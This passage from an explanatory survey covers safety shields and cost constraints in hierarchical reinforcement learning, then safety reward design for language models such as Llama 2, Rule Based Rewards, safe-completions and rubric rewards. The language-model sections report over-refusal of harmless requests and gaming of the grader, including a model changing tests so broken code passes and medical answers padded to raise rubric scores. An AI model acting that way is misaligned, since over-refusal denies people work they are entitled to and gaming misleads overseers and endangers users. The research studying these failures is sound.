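The option shield added little computing time. On the large map, running 100,000 steps with the option shield took 104 seconds when the critic was trained in advance and 156 seconds when it learned during training. The plain option agent took 115 seconds, and the one-step shield took 182 seconds.

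### Fewer violations, fewer agents that learn

Ascari and colleagues call their penalty agent "reward shaping", but its added reward is a fixed penalty for each broken rule. None of their agents used potential-based shaping, so the results don't show whether it would have helped.

Six penalties from 0.1 to 1 were tested, with five runs each. On the large map, every setting had an average return of zero and between 139 and 147 violations. On the stochastic map, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced violations by only about a sixth, from 112 to 94, with almost the same return.

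Even a penalty of 0.1 stopped the agent from learning the large map, which the plain option agent learned. With the base reward alone, a violation and a timeout are both worth 0, so an agent that hasn't yet found the goal loses nothing by exploring. Once violations have a penalty, avoiding the dangerous streets becomes the best behaviour the agent has found. This would explain the result, but the experiments did not test it. They also did not try penalties below 0.1 or penalties that started small and grew later.

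The trade-off between violations and task success is clearer with the Lagrangian agent. Its multiplier rises faster with a larger step size. The table gives results for the strictest and loosest cost limits on the large map, with three runs per setting.

| Step size | Return, limit 0 | Violations, limit 0 | Return, limit 0.3 | Violations, limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 | 0.610 | 835 |
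| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 | 0.606 | 832 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 | 0.402 | 481 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 | 0.164 | 350 |

A return of 0.607 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 100 steps. The values 0.405 and 0.203 are almost exactly two thirds and one third of it, so probably two runs learned the task in the first case and one in the second, while the rest earned nothing. A stricter multiplier therefore reduced the number of runs that learned to drive, rather than producing more careful drivers.

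Among the 16 Lagrangian settings, those with a return above 0.6 had at least 773 violations. An 83% reduction from 773 would leave about 130 violations for the option shield with a critic learned during training. That is slightly fewer than for the penalty agents, which never reached the goal.

### A dangerous option stays available

Reweighting only slightly reduces the chance of choosing a moderately risky option. Suppose the policy is equally likely to choose a perfectly safe option and the ten-step option that is 90% safe. The shield lowers the chance of choosing the riskier option from 50% to 47%. If the designer had cut the same street into ten one-step options, each would be about 99% safe, and the shield would lower the chance of choosing it only to 49.7%. The protection therefore depends on the length of the options, even on the same street.

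The agent can also keep choosing a very dangerous option if the policy gives that option a high enough probability. If the policy gives it a 99% probability and the critic rates it 1% safe, the agent still chooses it about half the time. The critic's estimates must therefore be accurate even close to zero. A network usually produces a probability with the sigmoid function σ(z), which needs z ≈ −13.8 to reach one in a million. On the large map, Ascari and colleagues raise the sigmoid to the fourth power, so z ≈ −3.4 is enough.

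When all options are equally dangerous, the weights cancel and the shield has no effect. The shield can even make a trip more dangerous. Suppose the first option is perfectly safe but leads to an intersection where every next option is only 10% safe, while the second is 50% safe and leads to safe streets. A policy that chooses evenly between them completes 30% of its trips safely. The shield makes the first option twice as likely as the second, which lowers the share of safe trips to 23%. Training can correct this, because violations end the episode and the agent loses the goal reward, but the agent has to learn from failed trips.

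Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that the one-step method raises expected safety but does not guarantee that any particular step is safe.

### Shields with a fixed limit

A designer could instead block every option whose estimated safety is below, say, 90%. That would remove the worst options, but a trip made of ten options that are each 90% safe succeeds only 35% of the time. Könighofer and colleagues give a similar example with single actions, in which an agent has four chances to take an action with a 10% risk and must keep the total risk within 10%. A shield that checks only whether the agent could act carefully afterwards allows the action every time, and the total risk reaches 34%.

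Remembering past risks helps, but no shield can enforce a limit on total risk without also blocking some policies that meet the limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves this with a small example. A coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the risk of death is 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both does not. The shield observes only the room the agent has entered, so to block policies that are fatal in both rooms, it must also block some that are fatal in only one.

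Strict guarantees also require more knowledge than the option shield needs. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees that a safety limit holds throughout training, but only if the designer already knows how the safety-relevant part of the environment behaves. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs only a map of the possible transitions and estimates their probabilities during training. If the estimates put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Blocking it can prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to narrow that range. *ProSh* (2025) works without a model, but its guarantee depends on how accurate a learned critic is, and its theory mainly covers environments without randomness.

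### One number for every hazard

The rules for the large map combine the risks of hitting a pedestrian and entering the military zone into a single probability of safety. An option with a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian and one with a 10% chance of entering the zone both get 0.9, so the shield treats them alike. An engineer also can't tell from the number which rule was at risk. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often find a shield's decisions hard to interpret even when formal methods produced them.

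A separate critic for each rule would distinguish the hazards but would require a limit or a ranking for each one, which the single number avoids. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018), an earlier method for safer options, is even less specific about hazards because it reduces the variability of the return. It might not discourage an option that hit the same kerb on every trip, since that option's return could be very steady.

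The tests also assumed correct rules and perfect sensors, so the rules rated each individual action as either completely safe or completely unsafe. The tests therefore did not show how the method handles uncertain readings when it checks whole options. If a real sensor reported a 1% chance of a pedestrian in every empty cell, the method would rate an empty ten-step street as only about 90% safe.

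Ascari and colleagues list the fixed set of options and the use of a single simulator as limitations, and they suggest testing next in a more realistic driving simulator. Their agents also have no protection once an option has started, whereas the hybrid driving options of De Cooman and Suykens repeat their safety check at every step.

The shield also can't correct a mistake in the rules. The program for the large map treats stopping as safe in every cell. That is reasonable among pedestrians, but on a railway line like the one in Miami, the shield would count standing still in front of a train as 100% safe under the same rule.

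## Sub-policies that learn from rewards of their own

The agents in the city simulator learned only which option to choose, because the options were fixed. When an agent also learns its sub-policies, each one needs its own reward, since the base reward often arrives long after the sub-policy has ended. A sub-policy can then earn a high reward and still make the whole trip more dangerous.

### The nearest door

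*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes MAXQ, a method that splits a task into a tree of subtasks. In the paper's main example, a taxi fetches a passenger and takes them to a destination. Both halves involve driving to a given place, so they share a driving subtask, which the taxi has to learn only once. For each subtask, the programmer specifies when it ends, which actions and smaller subtasks it can use, and a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end. The pseudo-reward affects what the sub-policy learns but does not count towards the return of the whole task.

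Within subtask i, the value of running a smaller subtask a from state s is

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

V is the expected reward while a runs, and C is the expected reward from then until subtask i ends. The taxi loses 1 point per action and earns 20 for a delivery. If it needs two actions to fetch the passenger and eight to deliver them, fetching has V = −2 and C = 20 − 8 = 12, so the whole job is worth 10 points. For a smaller subtask, C counts reward only until that subtask ends, so the sub-policy learns nothing about what happens afterwards unless the pseudo-reward supplies that information.

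Dietterich therefore distinguishes two kinds of optimality. A policy is recursively optimal if every sub-policy is the best one for its own reward, given the sub-policies it calls. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the same structure has a higher return.

The two can differ when a subtask has more than one exit. For example, a delivery robot can leave its depot by one of two doors. It loses 1 point per step and 400 points if a vehicle hits it. The front door opens onto a busy road, where the chance of a collision is 5%, and the back door opens onto a quiet path.

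| | Front door | Back door |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | −4 | −10 |
| Steps after the door | −10 | −16 |
| Expected collision penalty | −20 | 0 |
| Whole trip | −34 | −26 |

The sub-policy for leaving the depot ends at the door, so it learns only from the first row. If both exits have the same pseudo-reward, it takes the front door. The next sub-policy then starts on the busy road and can only do as well as possible from there. This result is recursively optimal, but the hierarchically optimal policy uses the back door. Raising the collision penalty from 400 to 400,000 would not change the choice of door, because the sub-policy that chooses the door receives none of the penalty.

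Dietterich gives the example of a robot in a room with two doors. The rest of the trip is worth −2 from one door and −6 from the other. If the programmer uses these values as pseudo-rewards, the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal. In the depot, pseudo-rewards of −30 and −16 would make the robot take the back door. Potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at both doors could not do this, because it leaves the ranking of the exits unchanged.

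But the programmer has to know these values before the robot has learned the rest of the trip. Dietterich describes a 1995 method by Dean and Lin that guesses the values, solves all the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the undivided task. The right values also depend on where the robot is going. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that a designer can restore hierarchical optimality by passing the destination to the subtask as a parameter. The robot would need the traffic as a parameter too, and each added parameter gives it more cases to learn. Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because a sub-policy that ignores its context is easier to learn and reuse.

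In his experiments he used a simpler rule. Successful exits had a pseudo-reward of 0, and all others had a large negative one, such as −100. This would keep the robot away from the front door if the designer already knew the road was dangerous. He also warns that it is easy to define success wrongly. If the subtask for the second room counts any exit as success, the robot may leave by the nearest door, which leads back to the first room, and then walk between the rooms forever.

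In *Realizable Abstractions*, by Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), the high level specifies where each sub-policy should exit. The high-level model divides the environment into regions and gives the probability of moving from one to another. Each sub-policy has to carry out one of these moves with high probability and in few steps, a requirement the paper formulates as a constrained Markov decision process. The paper proves that the combined policy is then near-optimal. In the depot, the high level would tell the sub-policy to reach the quiet path instead of merely to leave. The designer must still supply the regions, and the algorithm can correct wrong rewards in the high-level model but not a bad division into regions.

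### One cost limit, kept at the top

In the depot, the danger was part of the base reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems* (Pankayaraj and Varakantham, 2023) instead treats danger as a constraint on the whole episode. In its method, HiLiTE, a high-level policy picks a subgoal, such as a doorway, and a low-level policy moves the agent there.

The high-level policy does not give each subgoal a share of the cost limit, although that would be the obvious design. Costs are usually continuous, so the policy would have to choose from infinitely many combinations of subgoal and share. Shares that are neither too strict nor too loose are also hard to find. Finally, low-level policies are usually rewarded based on their distance to the subgoal, and such a policy may stop short of the subgoal to stay within its share.

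HiLiTE leaves the limit whole and enforces it only at the high level. To do this, the program needs an estimate of the cost so far as well as the cost to come. Satija, Amortila and Pineau had introduced backward value functions for this purpose in 2020. With F(s) for the expected cost from state s to the end of the episode, B(s) for the expected cost from the start up to s, and c(s) for the cost of s itself, the condition is

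B(s) + F(s) − c(s) ≤ C,

where C is the limit. The program subtracts c(s) because both estimates include it. At the high level, the expected cost of walking to the subgoal takes the place of c(s).

If agents have accumulated an average cost of 15 when they reach a doorway, and the rest of the trip costs 12, the estimated total is 27, which is within a limit of 30. But B is an average over all the ways of arriving. If half the agents arrive with a cost of 0 and the other half with 30, their totals are 12 and 42, yet the condition gives the same result for both. This is consistent with a limit on expected cost, but it means the high-level policy can't detect when a particular trip has reached the limit.

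The program can learn B from ordinary forward experience because the forward and backward processes visit states equally often. Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that this also holds for a high-level policy whose choices take varying amounts of time. Their proof assumes that every attempt at a subgoal ends after a finite number of steps.

The low-level policy earns a reward only when it reaches the subgoal. It learns to maximise

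Q_L − λQ_C,

where Q_L is the expected reward for reaching the subgoal, Q_C is the expected cost and λ is a weight. Without a reward for distance, the agent gains nothing by walking up to a hazard and stopping there.

However, this objective includes neither the cost limit nor the cost already incurred. Suppose a subgoal is worth 100 and γ is 0.99. The agent can reach the subgoal in 10 steps by going through a pit, which incurs a cost of 10 on the fifth step, or in 40 steps by walking around it. It goes through the pit whenever λ is below about 2.5, regardless of how much of its cost allowance is left. The low-level reward therefore keeps costs down, but only the choice of subgoals can enforce the limit.

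Pankayaraj and Varakantham compared HiLiTE with two non-hierarchical constrained methods, one using backward value functions and the other using Lyapunov functions, a tool from control theory. They also compared it with a hierarchical agent that ignored costs. Each step into a pit or puddle incurred a cost of 10.

| Task | Cost limit | Constrained methods without levels | HiLiTE |
|---|---|---|---|
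| Four rooms | 30 | Neither met the limit | Met it, with the same reward as the agent that ignored costs |
| Grid with a key | 60 and 90 | Both met the limits, with much lower reward | Met them, with almost the reward of the agent that ignored costs |
| Puddles | 20 | One never reached the goal; the other stopped reaching it once it met the limit | Met it, with higher reward |

The results appear as learning curves without final figures. The subgoals were marked squares on the map, including the key and the final goal, so HiLiTE had information about the route that the non-hierarchical methods lacked. The comparison also leaves out an agent with the same subgoals and low-level penalty but no high-level limit, so it doesn't show how much the backward value functions contributed.

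### Unpredictable outcomes as a sign of danger

Safe Option-Critic, the method by Jain and colleagues that makes an option's returns less variable, needs neither a cost nor a limit. After each step, the agent compares what it expected with what it received plus what it now expects. The difference is

δ = r + γU(s′) − Q(s, o, a),

where Q is the value of taking action a while following option o, and U is the value of arriving in s′ with that option. Once the agent has learned these values, δ averages zero, and the average of δ² is its variance. The objective is

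J = E[Q(s₀, o₀) − ψE[δ²]],

where s₀ and o₀ are the first state and option of an episode, Q(s₀, o₀) is the value of starting with that option, and ψ sets how much variability matters.

They tested the method on a map of four rooms with a patch of slippery squares. Each slippery square gives a random reward between −15 and 15. The average is zero, as on normal squares, so an ordinary agent loses nothing on average by crossing the patch. With ψ = 0.05, the agent went around it, and its returns varied less. In this test, "unsafe" means only that the reward is variable, so the result confirms that the method avoids variability but not that doing so prevents harm.

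A failure that always happens adds no variability, as with the kerb that a robot hits on every trip. For example, a robot might have two one-step options that each deliver a parcel for 20 points and lose 10 points if the robot scrapes a parked car. The robot scrapes the car every time with option A and half the time with option B.

| | Average reward | Variance | J with ψ = 0.05 | J with ψ = 0.25 |
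|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always scrapes | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B, scrapes half the time | 15 | 25 | 13.75 | 8.75 |

When ψ is above 0.2, the objective favours the certain collision. With a smaller ψ, the agent makes the better choice, but only because the base reward already penalises scrapes. Without that penalty, both options would earn 20 points with no variance. The objective also penalises harmless variation, so a street where customers sometimes tip would look dangerous.

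The penalty also covers only the first state and option of each episode. Episodes on the four-room map start in random squares, so the penalty eventually applies everywhere. But for a delivery robot that always starts in its depot, the penalty would apply only to the first option it chooses there. Jain and colleagues suggest extending the penalty to the whole episode.

On three Atari games, the best settings raised the average score from 2,285 to 2,711 in Ms. Pac-Man, from 761 to 925 in Amidar and from 16,881 to 17,642 in Q*bert. The gain in Q*bert is small compared with the variation between games, and the Q*bert score fell to 298 with ψ = 0.25. These scores don't measure how safely the agent played.

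In the 2021 journal version, Jain and colleagues argue that a hierarchy is automatically safe if every part of it respects the safety conditions, so their variance penalty changes how options behave but not when they end. The depot is a counterexample, because walking to the front door is predictable and harmless but the danger begins with the next sub-policy. The car that hit the broken-down van had also switched between two manoeuvres that were each safe at the start.

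### Imagined steps towards a safe subgoal

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, add safety terms at both levels. In their method, ITES, the high-level policy sets a new subgoal every 10 or 20 steps, and the low-level policy earns more the closer it gets. A cost model estimates the probability that a position is safe. The high-level policy learns to maximise

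Q_task − w₁ × (excess distance) + w₂ × P(subgoal is safe) − λQ_cost.

The excess distance discourages subgoals that the low-level policy can't reach in time. Q_cost is the expected cost from now to the end of the episode. Gorbov and colleagues added it because the high-level policy otherwise learned to choose safe positions behind obstacles, and the low-level policy then had to find a long way around them.

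The route to a safe subgoal can still be unsafe, since a robot may speed up too much as it approaches. The low-level policy therefore also learns from a world model. During training, it acts in this model for a random number of steps, fewer than the interval between subgoals, and its objective includes the estimated safety of the state it reaches. Checking one random state covers the whole path on average. Adding up the costs of all the imagined states made training less stable.

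The main tests used two mazes for the simulated ant and a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. The ant incurs a cost of 1 for each step it is too close to a wall, and the arm incurs the same cost for each step the object is in a hazardous area. The table gives averages over five runs. SafeDreamer and TD3-Lagrangian are non-hierarchical methods that use a Lagrange multiplier. SafeDreamer also uses a world model.

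| Task | Cost limit | ITES success | ITES cost | SafeDreamer success | SafeDreamer cost | TD3-Lagrangian success | TD3-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 0% | 13.0 | 13% | 133.5 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183.0 | 0% | 216.3 | 0% | 128.7 |
| Pushing | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 0% | 6.7 | 5% | 54.7 |

In the C-shaped maze, SafeDreamer and two other non-hierarchical methods had low costs mainly because the ant stood still. The cost limits are also quite loose, since the ant is allowed to spend 200 of its 500 steps in the danger zone of the W-shaped maze.

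ITES met all three limits on average. Gorbov and colleagues write that it did so consistently across runs, but they give the cost in the C-shaped maze as 15.2 ± 17.3. If 17.3 is the standard deviation over the five runs, at least one run exceeded the limit of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 can't vary that much.

Much of ITES's success at reaching the goal comes from its hierarchy. In the C-shaped maze, the hierarchical method ITES builds on reached the goal about as often without any safety terms, as did a version with a Lagrange multiplier. ITES added a 42% reduction in cost violations. Removing its low-level safety term made costs vary more, because the ant crossed danger zones on the way to safe subgoals. Removing the high-level terms raised the cost substantially.

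On shorter navigation tasks, with a safety cost limit of 40, methods without a hierarchy did better. With a simulated car, ITES earned a reward of 18.3 at a cost of 21.7, while SafeDreamer earned 6.6 at a cost of zero. Both stayed within the limit, but a designer who doesn't want the car in the danger zone at all might prefer SafeDreamer despite its lower reward.

The multiplier λ in ITES rises when Q_cost, the predicted future cost, exceeds the limit. But the program compares Q_cost with the whole limit even in the middle of an episode. If the ant has already accumulated 20 of the 25 allowed and Q_cost is another 20, λ falls, even though the total would be 40. HiLiTE's backward value function would count the first 20, at least on average.

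The low-level safety term has no multiplier. Its weight was 6 in the mazes and pushing tasks and 0.001 in the navigation tasks, so a designer who moves ITES to a new task may have to search a wide range of weights. The imagined steps also offer little protection at first. After 30,000 random steps of preparation, the cost model recognised only 20–30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become competent. All the tests were in simulation.

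### Several budgets for one trip

HiLiTE and ITES each handle only one cost. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) notes that most constrained methods do the same. If two sub-policies share several cost limits, it is unclear which part of the system should divide those limits between them.

Suppose the delivery robot may spend at most 30 seconds close to pedestrians and 20 seconds on the road during a trip. It has to pass a market and then cross a bridge.

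| Part of the trip | Seconds near pedestrians | Seconds on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Market, through the crowd | 25 | 0 |
| Market, along the road | 5 | 12 |
| Bridge | 3 | 8 |

Both routes past the market fit within the limits for the whole trip. If the designer splits each budget evenly, giving each part of the trip 15 seconds near pedestrians and 10 on the road, neither route is allowed. The right split depends on the route, and the high-level policy can't determine how much of each budget a route uses until the sub-policies have learned that route.

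A high-level policy can learn to divide a budget among subgoals. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026), the policy picks a subgoal and then assigns it a whole number of units from the remaining budget. This is manageable with one budget, but with seven subgoals and three budgets that each have ten possible shares, the policy would have 7 × 10³ = 7,000 combinations to choose from.

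*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) guarantees that an agent stays within its yearly and total budgets. The high level decides what fraction to spend, and the low level selects repairs, excluding any combination it can't afford. This works when the agent knows the price of a repair before ordering it. Risk is harder to divide than money because the robot finds out how long it was near pedestrians only by making the trip.

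A share of a budget can also distort a sub-policy, as the depot's exits can. If the market sub-policy earns nothing for unused seconds, it will use all of them to arrive slightly earlier, even if the bridge sub-policy then has too few. A pseudo-reward for the unused seconds would correct this, but its proper size depends on what the later sub-policies could do with them. The depot needed two exit values, one for each door. With three budgets and ten possible remainders for each, it would need 2,000, one for each combination of door and remainders.

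A sub-policy can react to a budget running out only if it knows how much is left. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) writes the remaining budget into the text that a language-model agent reads at each turn. In two of its test environments, even the action that ends the task uses some of the budget, so the agent must keep enough in reserve to finish.

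The robot needs a similar reserve. If its pedestrian budget runs out in the middle of the market, standing still doesn't help, because people keep walking past, and moving onto the road uses up the other budget. The sub-policy could return control to the high-level policy, which might transfer some seconds from the bridge. If there are none to spare, every action breaks a limit, and the designers need a priority order to decide which limit to break. The low-level policies in HiLiTE and ITES receive only the current state and the subgoal, so they behave the same way before and after a budget runs out unless the designers add the remaining budgets to the state.

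## Language models trained on many safety rules

A chatbot's failure modes include giving harmful help, refusing harmless requests, lecturing the user and cheating on tasks, for example by changing a test so that broken code passes. Most training methods combine these failures in a single reward, just as the driving designers combined collisions and lane departures.

When a language model learns by reinforcement, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next piece of text. The reward usually comes only when the answer is complete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the language model drifts from the version that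 existed before RLHF.

### A gate between two scores

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the rule for combining their scores, R_s and R_h, which both lie between 0 and 1:

R = R_s if the prompt is tagged as risky or R_s < 0.15, and R_h otherwise.

The program then rescales R and subtracts the KL penalty. Suppose someone asks an ordinary, untagged question about cleaning products. A good answer with a safety score of 0.9 and a helpfulness score of 0.8 earns 0.8. An answer that recommends a poisonous mixture might score 0.1 on safety and 0.95 on helpfulness, and earns 0.1. The gate prevents helpfulness from making up for the danger, but it doesn't give safety strict priority, because a safe but almost useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 earns less than the dangerous one.

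On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but they included only 55% of all the unsafe answers. If the same holds for untagged prompts, almost half of the unsafe answers there keep their helpfulness score.

On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so a refusal gets the same reward as an equally safe, useful answer. An early version of the model wrote a scam email requesting $10,000 when asked. The final version refused, called the request unethical and advised the user to use the internet for "positive and beneficial purposes". The refusal was preachy, and the reward formula has no separate term for tone.

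Meta's researchers also increased the safety data from nothing to about 100,000 examples, alongside about 900,000 examples for helpfulness. The average safety score rose considerably and the average helpfulness score stayed the same, although both scores came from Meta's own reward models. The model refused harmless requests more often, a problem called over-refusal. This remained rare on the ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05%, so an average over them would miss it. It was much more common on 210 prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

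### Rules as yes-or-no statements

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from OpenAI that also scores tone. A policy first assigns each request a type of response. The model should comply with harmless requests, briefly refuse requests for criminal advice, and sympathetically decline requests about self-harm. The method then checks the answer against simple statements called propositions, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content".

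A grader, which is another language model, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The program also combines propositions into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. Depending on the type of response, this gives 18 to 23 numbers φᵢ for each answer. The total reward for answer c to prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_help(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c),

where R_help comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. This is a sum of rewards and penalties like those for driving, but a program fits the weights. It uses pairs of sample answers that the policy has already ranked, and it minimises the average of

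max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)).

This loss is zero once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

One example is a request for instructions to build a bomb. Mu and colleagues also tried hand-set weights of 1 for an ideal answer, −1/3 for an unacceptable one and −1 for disallowed content, and then the same weights multiplied by ten. The helpfulness scores in this table are invented.

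| Answer | Class | Helpfulness | Total | Total with tenfold weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | Ideal | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Refusal with a lecture | Unacceptable | 1.0 | 0.67 | −2.33 |
| Instructions | Disallowed | 3.0 | 2.0 | −7.0 |

With the smaller weights, the instructions have the highest total. The loss for the short refusal and the instructions is then 1 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 1.5, so fitting would push the weights towards values that rank the two correctly. When Mu and colleagues tested the bomb request, the model trained only on helpfulness refused with a lecture, while the model trained with rules apologized briefly and refused.

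### Unsafe answers against needless refusals

The main comparison used three large models. The first learned only from helpfulness data, the second also learned from human comparisons of answers to risky prompts, and the third learned from the rules. Human evaluators judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a grader judged a separate set.

| Training | Unsafe, human evaluation | Over-refusal, human evaluation | Unsafe, automated | Over-refusal, automated |
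|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Human safety comparisons | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.1% |

The human comparisons removed nearly all unsafe answers, but the resulting model refused about one harmless request in seven, including one to explain the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The rules removed just over half of the unsafe answers and added far fewer refusals.

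Mu and colleagues combine the two rates in an F1 score, which weights them equally. The rules scored 97.1 and the human comparisons scored 91.7. But an unsafe answer may do much more harm than a needless refusal. If both rates applied to the same number of requests, the human comparisons would do better once an unsafe answer counted more than about 4.5 times as much. The automated results rely on the propositions used in training, so the human evaluation is better evidence, although it included only 70 requests that called for a firm refusal.

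The same exchange appeared when the researchers added the rules to the reward model trained on human comparisons. In a medium-sized model, over-refusal fell from 24.7% to 8.3%, while unsafe answers rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten had the opposite effect. Unsafe answers fell from 3.8% to 1.4% and over-refusal rose from 9.7% to 12.3%. (The appendix appears to print the headings of these two columns the wrong way round, so these figures follow the order that fits the text.)

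An earlier model trained on human comparisons refused every harmless request in the test, which also gave it a perfect safety score. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless requests included a refusal as a bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, but it was enough to make the language model refuse harmless requests. The team corrected the data by adding refusals from a list of about 50 as bad answers.

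Later methods still add up scores. *SAVeR²* (2026) is a safety reward with three adjustable weights, and training became unstable when one weight was four times as large as the other two. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 1.5 points for a safe answer to a harmful prompt. For a prompt that is only sensitive, it gives 0.5 points for safety and 1 point for complying.

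If the program simply adds these points, they determine how cautious the model should be when it can't tell which kind of prompt it has received. If the prompt is harmful with probability x, refusing earns 1.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 + x on average. Complying earns 1.5(1 − x), if the answer is safe whenever the prompt is merely sensitive. Refusing is therefore better only when x is above 40%. These points favor answering a request that has a 39% chance of being harmful, which few developers would knowingly choose, much as the driving rewards implied a break-even crash rate.

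### Partial help in place of refusal

A model that must either comply or refuse has no good response to a question with both harmless and harmful uses. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows. The reward is

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. It multiplies requirements in the same way as the race car's potential. An answer also counts as helpful if it explains a refusal well or offers a useful alternative.

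For example, a question about setting off fireworks might have these possible answers, with invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safety standards and a checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General advice with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The bare refusal now receives very little reward, which discourages over-refusal. A full violation receives none, however helpful it is. But the answer with the borderline detail scores slightly higher than the perfectly safe one. A graded safety score allows this trade of safety for helpfulness, as it would for the delivery robot in a crowd, but a strict yes-or-no score would treat minor and severe violations alike.

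They tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. In a controlled comparison, the model trained with the method was safer than a model trained to refuse on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly malicious ones. Its remaining failures were less severe, and its safe answers were more helpful. They found a similar pattern when comparing GPT-5 with the older model o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

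### Rubrics that reward the wrong details

Developers can also write a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents this as a generalisation of training on mathematics and code, where a single check shows whether the answer is correct. For open questions, a grader marks each criterion i with sᵢ = 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the usual reward is the weighted sum

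R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_m s_m) / (sum of the positive weights),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Criteria for things to avoid have negative weights.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this reward on medical questions with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. "Coverage" measures how well answers meet detailed criteria like those used in training. "Appropriateness" measures how well they meet criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The researchers kept these criteria out of training. A language model graded the answers on both measures.

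| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In another answer, it wrote 2,165 characters before advising the user to call emergency services.

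To find out why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recalculated the reward. Mentioning one more concrete item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rephrasing an answer changed it. A model can therefore increase its reward by replacing its most important recommendation with a mention of something else.

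Their alternative puts related criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group worth 1 point contains a difficult decision about urgency, which the model gets right 20% of the time, and two easy reminders, which it includes 90% of the time. With a plain sum, improving any of the three by 10 percentage points raises the expected reward by 0.033. With the group, and assuming that the three are independent, improving the difficult decision raises it by

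0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081,

while improving one of the reminders raises it by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018. The difficult decision is now worth 4.5 times as much. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

Grouping recovered 10.8 points of appropriateness, but the model still scored far below its untrained version. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the untrained model's cautious answers, which left out most of the required content. The grouped reward still adds points across groups, so a high score in one group can offset a low score in another. On the two science tests, the grouped reward did slightly worse than the plain sum.

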